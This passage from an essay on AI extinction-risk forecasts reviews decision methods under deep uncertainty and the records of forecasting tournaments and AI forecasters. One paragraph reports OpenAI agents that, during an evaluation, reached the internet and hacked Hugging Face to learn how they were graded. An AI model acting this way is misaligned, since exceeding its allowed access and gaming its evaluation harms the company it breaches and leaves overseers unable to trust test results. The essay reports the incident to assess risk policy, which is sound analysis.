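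The commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk, because forecasters could estimate the risk under each policy, and the minister needs the difference between those estimates anyway. These estimates would be at least as hard to justify as a single p(doom), and most people who state a p(doom) don't provide them.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what such forecasts are meant to achieve. People often make predictions for conversation, attention or reputation. Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer, asked the man when he would die. The astrologer saved his own life by answering that he would die three days before the king. Forecasts can also help with decisions, but accuracy may not be enough. Harford retells a story about planners at a large computer manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power.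 Their figures might have been perfectly accurate, but they had not considered whether people would want that power in mainframes, which the company made, or in laptops and games consoles.

In the same way, a government with a correct p(doom) still wouldn't know which safeguards to require, and might not even know how worried to be. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would set the limit for optimism about a thousand times lower. Harford sees some advantage in a new project, involving Tetlock, that forecasts smaller AI-caused disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people. People can check those forecasts and may learn something about larger risks from the results.

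### Ignorance as a reason for leaving AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to ignore the estimates, and they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another commenter objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. The claim that restrictions would raise the risk is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, and it too lacks a reference class or tested theory.

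*AI as Normal Technology* argues that restrictions would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it, and only those companies' staff could do some kinds of safety research. These mechanisms are plausible, but people worried about AI describe plausible ones too. The essay also says it is uncertain whether AI policies would help or harm, and by how much. If so, nobody can be confident that restrictions would do harm.

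Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on a prediction that organisations will not trust AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in lesser ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from AI's gradual spread that it is continuous with past technologies. It is awkward to reject the industrial revolution as a guide to the size of the danger and then rely on earlier technologies for reassurance. They could answer that history offers qualitative lessons without probabilities, but their opponents could make the same argument.

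The 2025 essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. This means that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The essay compares it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. The 2 per cent chance was a good reason to take those measurements, and astronomers had seven years to do so. But research on misalignment might not produce an answer before someone builds such an AI. *Radical Optionality* makes the general point that uncertainty tempts governments to delay, but that delay has its own risks.

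Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to limit freedom, so their 2024 essay leaves out the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is reasonable if only the state's actions need justifying. But the people whom AI might kill have not agreed to the risk either, and governments sometimes put the burden on the other side, as when they require a drug company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks that none of their arguments is decisive and that this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's own solution is to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are clearly worth having, but they could still be far too weak if the risk is high.

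Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed their views somewhat. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They now see an urgent need for policies to prevent loss of control, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think the incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still far from causing serious harm.

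Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework is correct unless and until there is a sharp break with the past, for instance because AI starts to improve itself. A government that adopts the framework therefore has to judge how likely such a break is, with no more past cases to judge from than the forecasters have.

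## Ways to describe and decide under ignorance without a single probability

Someone who finds every estimate of extinction risk unconvincing can still take the danger into account without adopting one. Statisticians and philosophers have ways to describe ignorance using more than one number, and there are rules for choosing between policies when nobody knows the probabilities. Many of these methods are much older than the argument about AI.

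### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet that a marble drawn at random is red than that it is blue. Many of the same people would also rather bet that it is not red than that it is not blue.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg published this puzzle in 1961. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring red to blue implies *r* > *b*, while preferring "not red" to "not blue" implies *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*. People seem to be choosing the bets whose chances they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "not red". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that many experiments have found this pattern, though some suggest it is rarer than usually thought. It also mentions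 a rival explanation, that people suspect the bets are rigged.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities think the choices can be perfectly rational. They represent a person's belief by a set of probabilities, which we can picture as a committee. Every member has an exact opinion that fits the evidence. The members all give red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3. On a common version of this view, one option is better than another only if every member agrees that it is. If they disagree, the person has no preference, which is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two bets will choose either one if we add a dollar to its prize, but a divided committee may stay divided. (The philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses such sets in an argument about the long-run effects of charity.)

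A committee can learn from evidence only if it starts with some opinions. If its members' probabilities of extinction range from one in a million to one in ten, evidence that the danger is real will raise both ends of the range. But if the range starts at 0 to 1, it stays at 0 to 1 after any such evidence, because some member always starts with a probability so close to 0 that it remains close to 0. So a person who claims to know nothing about a risk can't learn anything about it, and anyone who wants a useful range has to rule out some probabilities beforehand.

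### Whether a rational person's credences must be exact

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even when it seems silly to demand one. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the person has to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

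Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. You care only about money, and you know someone is about to offer you these two bets, one after the other.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

A person with an exact credence would accept A if that credence was below 60 per cent and B if it was above 40 per cent, so they would always accept at least one bet. Your range runs from well below 40 per cent to well above 60 per cent, so each bet seems optional. But if you refuse both, you give up a guaranteed $5.

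Elga looks for a rule that would prevent this. One rule is to bet as though your credence were 45 per cent, the midpoint of the range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you, and there would be little point in having a range. Another is that refusing A commits you to accepting B. Elga objects that refusing A changes neither your evidence about the rain nor the sums you stand to win or lose on B.

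In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument fails against one rule. Under this rule, you work out the expected value of each option for every probability in your range, and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Looking ahead, you see that if you accept bet A you will also accept bet B, and together they guarantee $5, whereas if you refuse A you will refuse B too. So you accept both. Oddly, people who follow this rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong in any case.

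The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a range of probabilities might describe someone's beliefs correctly even if every rule for acting on it had flaws. That seems right, but a minister still has to decide what to do. Elga's bets show that if she considers safety measures one at a time and rejects each because its value is unclear, she may miss a combination that was certain to be worthwhile.

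### Belief and plausibility

In evidence theory, "belief" measures how far the evidence supports a claim, and "plausibility" measures how far it fails to rule the claim out. Lohn wants people who discuss AI risk to use both. For the die with three hidden faces, your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you have seen one star. Its plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces are known to be blank. The difference, 3/6, is your ignorance. Lohn writes this as the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which lists certainty for, certainty against and ignorance.

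Belief in a claim and belief in its opposite don't have to add up to 1. Suppose a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury should have 0.8 belief in his guilt but 0 belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation gives no information either way.

Two experts can give the same probability while having very different amounts of evidence. Lohn calculates a single probability by dividing the certainty for a claim by the total certainty for and against it, which leaves out the ignorance. With certainty for, certainty against and ignorance listed in that order, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe. The first expert has a lot of evidence, most of it against a catastrophe, while the second has almost none.

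Lohn applies this to the worried and sceptical groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, and gives their probabilities as 25 and 0.1 per cent. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, even though these probabilities differ by a factor of 250. The last column of the table adds a calculation that counts half of the ignorance towards catastrophe.

| | For | Against | Ignorance | Lohn's probability | Ignorance split evenly |
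|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 25% |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 50% |

If these triplets were correct, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. But nobody asked them for triplets, and Lohn thinks their beliefs probably did differ, because different arguments had persuaded them. The example also depends heavily on his formula, since splitting the ignorance evenly shrinks the gap from a factor of 250 to a factor of two. With 99.8 per cent ignorance, a probability of 25 per cent comes entirely from the ratio between two tiny amounts of evidence, and I doubt many experts know that ratio.

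### Combining two experts

Lohn then considers two imaginary experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85 and 80 per cent mean. If they stand for ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined belief in one rises to 0.32, with a plausibility of 1. If they stand for certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other.

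1. Both support a catastrophe to the extent of 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03.
2. Both support no catastrophe to the extent of 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68.
3. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, in which one expert supports a catastrophe and the other rules it out.
4. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042.
5. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

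Dempster's rule combines two experts' estimates of 15 and 20 per cent into support of only 4.2 per cent. Ordinary probability theory gives the same answer if both experts started at 50 per cent and then found separate evidence against a catastrophe. But if both started at 1 in 1,000 and separate evidence raised their estimates to 15 and 20 per cent, combining that evidence would give a probability of about 98 per cent. The triplets don't record where the experts started, so an analyst who applies the rule without finding out could be badly wrong.

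The experts may also have read the same articles, and then they don't have separate evidence to combine. For such cases Lohn recommends a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which would give about 17 per cent here. This is probably the better model for AI risk, because most experts know the same arguments.

Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such varied and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and might do it less accurately than with probabilities because they have had less practice. His main aim is to communicate risk better. He suggests that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Those are good questions even without using a combination rule. However, officials should be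 careful with the answers, because a plausibility of 0.997 can simply mean that an expert knows almost nothing.

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of these methods, as agreeing that they offer a rich language for describing evidence. Pearl (1990) adds in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that the available methods for basing decisions on evidence can't use this richness. His main objection is that belief measures the chance that the evidence proves a claim, when people usually want to know the chance that the claim is true.

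In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin, so Paul has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Yet Paul's belief score for winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. Learning the filling would raise his score to 1/2, whether it was ham or turkey. A person who acted on belief scores would therefore pay to learn the filling, although the answer can't affect the odds. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing policies by their belief scores, but not for an official who only wants to know how much evidence an expert has.

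### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose the finance minister can spend $10 billion either on the programme to reduce extinction risk or on bednets, which would save 2.5 million lives. Her advisers think the programme would cut the risk by either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 million, but they won't say which is more likely. The table gives expected lives saved, counting only people now alive.

| | Cut of 1 in 1,000 | Cut of 1 in 100 million | Worst result | Largest regret |
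|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | 8.2 million | 82 | 82 | 2.5 million |
| Bednets | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 5.7 million |

Maximin favours bednets because their worst result is better. Minimax regret instead chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much less it achieves than the best option would have in the same circumstances. If the minister buys bednets when the larger cut was available, she saves 5.7 million fewer lives than she could have. If she funds the programme and the cut is tiny, she saves 2.5 million fewer. Minimax regret therefore favours the programme.

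Both rules work without probabilities for the two columns, but their results depend on which columns the advisers include. If they add a cut of 1 in 100, the largest regret from buying bednets rises to 79.5 million lives. If they count 10¹⁶ future lives, the programme saves 100 million people even in its worse column, and both rules favour it. But if the cut might be zero, maximin favours bednets again, however many future people there are.

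Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option isn't chosen, which is hard to justify. Suppose the minister could fund a medical AI project that saves 10 million people if AI is so safe that the programme achieves little, and nobody otherwise. The largest regret is now about 10 million lives for the programme, 8.2 million for the medical project and 7.5 million for bednets, so she should switch from the programme to bednets.

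### Planning for many futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for real decisions, which involve far more than two possibilities. The method uses computer models to explore possible futures instead of predicting one. Analysts first agree with officials on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties. They then test each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and redesign it to fail less often. A robust policy in this sense does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

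In the minister's case, the programme does worse than bednets if it cuts the risk by less than the break-even amount of about 1 in 3,300. The analysts might then suggest spending $1 billion at first on research and early warning, and deciding in advance which findings would justify spending the rest. This is sensible if warnings are likely to arrive in time, but less helpful for a danger that could cause extinction without much warning, because nobody can adapt afterwards.

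### The precautionary principle

Some people would put the burden of proof on whoever creates a danger. Under the precautionary principle, a serious threat can justify protective action before anyone has established its probability, but Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the principle notoriously difficult to define. Steel builds each version from three parts: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. For example, if a technology could kill millions of people, and scientists know of a plausible way this could happen, regulators should postpone it. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This means that a version of the principle must not recommend against its own precaution, and that officials should choose efficiently among the precautions that pass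 this test.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects broad versions of the precautionary principle because regulations create risks too. He defends a narrower version for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. In those cases, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case, after taking that option's costs into account. This is close to maximin, but he applies it only to a small class of problems.

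Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule. If people suspect that an action could severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. They treat such cases as problems of "ruin", in which a whole system can fail completely. A gambler who loses some money can play again, but one who loses everything can't, so a good average return is little comfort. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* independent exposures is

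1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 1 per cent after 10 exposures, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 99.3 per cent after 5,000. A society that accepts every new technology that has a small chance of destroying it will therefore probably destroy itself eventually.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the exposures continue and the risk doesn't fall. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each time, the total risk never reaches 2 per cent. The number of exposures also matters. At a constant risk of one in a million per century, humanity would take about 69 million years to reach an even chance of ruin. So the argument is a good reason not to accept such risks repeatedly, but it can't show that any particular risk is too high to take once.

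### Whether precaution contradicts itself

Critics often object that precaution can forbid both acting and not acting. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but it might also help to prevent a pandemic that would kill billions of people. A government could neither allow the AI nor ban it under a rule that forbids any choice with a suspected risk of global disaster. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this by limiting their rule to specific kinds of problem, which helps when only one side of a choice threatens the whole world. Steel would tighten the knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence of harm is needed before precaution applies, until the principle no longer ruled out the precaution it called for. That works if the evidence for one danger is clearly better than the evidence for the other, but judging this is similar to judging which danger is more probable.

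The philosopher Martin Peterson gave a more formal objection in 2006. He proved that no rule for choosing between actions can meet all of the following conditions.

1. If one action is more likely than another to lead to an equally bad catastrophe, we should prefer the other.
2. If one action turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and sometimes better, we should prefer it.
3. Some change in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for a change in the chances of better and worse ordinary outcomes.
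4. We can rank all actions consistently from best to worst.

The conflict is mainly between the first and third conditions. If a higher chance of catastrophe can be exactly offset, we should be indifferent between two actions with different chances of catastrophe, which the first condition rules out.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) notes that people generally apply the precautionary principle only when they can't assign probabilities or make accurate predictions. Peterson's first condition requires them to compare likelihoods, so it may not describe the principle that most of its supporters have in mind. The article also distinguishes using the principle to select an action from using it to set general conditions on how people choose. Peterson's proof concerns the first use. A government could still hold that uncertainty alone never justifies ignoring a serious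 threat, though it would need another way to decide how to respond.

### Whether aversion to ambiguity favours the far future

People who prefer known chances to unknown ones, as many do with Ellsberg's urn, are averse to ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion seems to count against longtermism, because we know much more about what bednets achieve than about what AI safety research achieves. Greaves and MacAskill claimed in an early draft of their paper that uncertainty of this kind supports strong longtermism, but in the 2021 version they claim only that ambiguity aversion doesn't undermine it. They also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, though some philosophers disagree.

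Their more interesting argument is that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world turns out, not in the difference the altruist makes. Suppose you will receive $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls is red. You can add a bet that pays $100 if a ball is black, using either the same draw or a draw from another urn that is known to be half black. The bet on the same draw is more ambiguous by itself, but it guarantees you $100 overall. Similarly, a pandemic programme with unclear benefits might leave the future of the world no more ambiguous than before.

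Whether this helps longtermism depends on which uncertainty an altruist cares about. Suppose the risk of extinction is somewhere between 0.1 and 20 per cent, and a $10 billion programme would cut that risk by a hundredth of its value. Counting only people now alive, the programme saves 82,000 expected lives at the low end and 16.4 million at the high end. An altruist who wants to be sure of making a difference will focus on the low end and buy bednets instead, while one who worries about how badly things could go for the world will focus on the high end and fund the programme.

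But if the programme might remove nothing, the worst case for the world is a 20 per cent risk and a useless programme, and the second altruist should buy bednets too. So Greaves and MacAskill's argument works well when people know how to reduce a risk but not how large it is. For AI it may be the other way round, since Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard evidence on the cost-effectiveness of safety work.

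Imprecise probabilities raise a similar problem. If even one member of the committee thinks bednets do more good, the comparison is unsettled. Greaves and MacAskill say such a member would have to believe that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that the risk of catastrophe from AI is 0.001 per cent, and that a billion dollars would remove only 0.001 per cent of that risk. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. They don't think a reasonable committee would include this member, but they are more confident that nobody should adopt these numbers as a single best estimate.

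Another objection is that many people who use methods for deep uncertainty have no special dislike of ambiguity. They want the best results, but think expected-value calculations are unreliable when the inputs are guesses. They would rather plan, act, watch what happens and adapt. They might favour bednets or economic growth, because these bring quick results and probably do some lasting good. Greaves and MacAskill's replies about ambiguity don't answer this objection, because they concern which gambles are better, not how fallible people should look for good ones. But the same approach could equally favour disease monitoring or research on AI, which would help people notice a danger while they can still respond.

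### Whether robust policies avoid probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies fit this approach. They include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, requirements to report accidents, and legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems. Most of these are cheap and easy to reverse, and a government could adopt them without settling on a probability of extinction.

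Choosing a robust policy would still require some judgement of probability, because no policy is robust against everything. Analysts have to decide which futures to include, and they leave out an alien invasion, for example, because they think it is too unlikely to matter. If they then choose the policy that succeeds in the most futures, they are in effect treating each future on their list as equally probable. Dividing the dangerous futures more finely could therefore change their choice, even if they had learned nothing new.

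These judgements can be much rougher than a p(doom). To keep a future on the list, analysts need only think it likely enough to prepare for, and people who disagree about whether its probability is 1 or 10 per cent can agree on that. Rough judgements are harder to use for measures such as licences for developing powerful AI, which could prevent a catastrophe if the danger is real but would do considerable harm if it isn't. No option does well in both futures, so a government has to decide how much weight to give each.

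## How estimates are produced and what their record shows

A government comparing possible futures needs to know whether the published probabilities are informative. For some natural hazards, they clearly are. Most figures for AI come from asking people, and researchers can now compare some of those people's earlier forecasts with what happened.

### From craters to personal judgement

Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions leave craters and layers of ash, so scientists can count past events and estimate how often they occur. In 2008, Ord and colleagues cited a probability of about 1 in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact, or 1 in 10 million per century. Greaves and MacAskill use 1 in 150 million. Astronomers have since found most of the largest asteroids, which may explain the difference.

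Humanity's survival also limits how high the natural risk of extinction can be. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a trillion. At 1 in 1,000 per century it would have been 5 per cent, and at 1 in 10,000 it would have been 74 per cent. The total natural risk is therefore probably below 1 in 1,000 per century.

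For new technologies, which have no such record, some analysts build a model. As Bates reports in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 per cent. He later raised his estimate to about 10 per cent, apparently without publishing which probabilities he had changed. The model makes his reasoning easier to criticise, but each of the six numbers is still a judgement.

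Toby Ord uses several methods to produce the estimates in *The Precipice*. For the next century, he uses the geological record to put the risk at 1 in a million for asteroids and comets and 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes. The figures that Shulman and Thornley borrowed, about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI, are his own judgements. Nearly all of his total of one in six therefore comes from the hazards with the weakest evidence. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent, and many forecasters give much less than 3.

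Surveys replace one person's judgement with many people's, but the answers depend heavily on the question. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Another expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that kills a tenth of humanity at only 0.3 per cent. The MIT survey presumably counted much smaller events as catastrophic.

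*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The forecast rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. People can check whether a model has passed such a test, and so which forecast applies.

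### A tournament that changed few minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on questions that resolve fairly soon. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accuracy, as well as arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On some long-range questions, they rewarded participants for how well they predicted others' answers.

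After months of discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The two groups were hardly any closer than when they started.

The forecasts also vary widely, which the medians do not show. One commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noticed forecasts of exactly zero, which may have been due to rounding. Another noted that 13 members of Samotsvety, the forecasting team with the excellent record, had put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent. The questions differ, because a takeover might not kill everyone, but that figure is about 65 times as high as the one from another group chosen for its forecasting skill.

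The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics' estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the participants searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would close only about one percentage point of the gap on average.

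The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance. So they disagreed more about how soon AI could go badly wrong, and whether people would have time to respond, than about whether it could happen.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found something similar when they used language models to analyse podcast interviews. Speakers who disagreed about existential risk differed over what causes what and what will happen, but rarely over present facts or whether extinction would be bad. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with dangerous AI, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible. Evidence could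 in principle settle such questions, although some of it may arrive only once the AI exists.

### How the first questions turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

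| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This favours the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent questions would imply, because all four results reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. The evidence also concerns only how quickly AI improves, and someone could expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill anyone.

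The experts did worse on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate in only one. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

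Individual members of both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, and experts less so. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. This is a reason to distrust any low estimate of AI risk that depends on slow progress.

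### Newer forecasts from people and machines

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In May and June 2026, it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

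In September 2026 the institute also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast similar events. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with an explanation. The dashboard shows the median of the four probabilities. The models' figures below come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
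|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so a large part of any disagreement about risk could be about the speed of progress. The models' forecasts for those years are slightly above the experts' forecasts under rapid progress, but they vary considerably among the four models. For 2050 they range from 1.5 per cent (Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra).

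Smaller disasters will provide a better test of these forecasts. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70 per cent. A person can therefore think extinction very unlikely and still expect serious accidents.

On ordinary questions, AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters. Metaculus runs a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. They had won by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 a year before that. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

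On another test, ForecastBench, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. *Not So Fast*, its response, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It also notes that one older model's forecasts almost perfectly matched the market prices it was shown. These criticisms of ForecastBench are fair, but they don't explain the Metaculus results, because the professionals there make new forecasts each season and Metaculus hides them from the AI systems.

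### Why skill on short questions may not carry over

The spring Metaculus contest included questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Forecasters can look up earlier quarters for such a question, and they learn the answer within months. When they forecast extinction, they have no earlier cases to consult and get no feedback. Expecting little change also works well on most short-term questions, as the success of the simple rules shows, but it gives the wrong answer in the cases that matter most here.

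In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with how worried people were about long-term risk. This is limited evidence, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. The institute can check again when more questions resolve in 2030, but even a much longer record couldn't show whether someone's estimate of 1 per cent should have been one in a million, for the reasons given in the section on unreliable estimates.

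A minister also needs to know what would happen if she adopted a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct forecast can mislead her about a policy's effect. For example, if governments pass strict AI laws mainly after alarming accidents, catastrophes might be more common in futures with strict laws, even if the laws made everyone safer. The institute's researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI can separate cause from correlation, because they can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

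AI has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and that it has since done so. People who predicted technical progress well may not do as well on politics and culture, which will also affect whether AI causes a catastrophe. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions about AI up to 2026. Most of the technical ones held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not.

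### When the argument behind a number is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn their warning about flawed safety arguments into a formula. Suppose a scientific report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of *X* if *A* is true. The chance that people should act on is

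P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the first term is 0.999 × 1 in a billion, almost exactly the report's figure. The second term is a thousandth of the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The table shows how much the total changes with that chance.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance | Expected deaths among 8.2 billion people |
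|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 16 |

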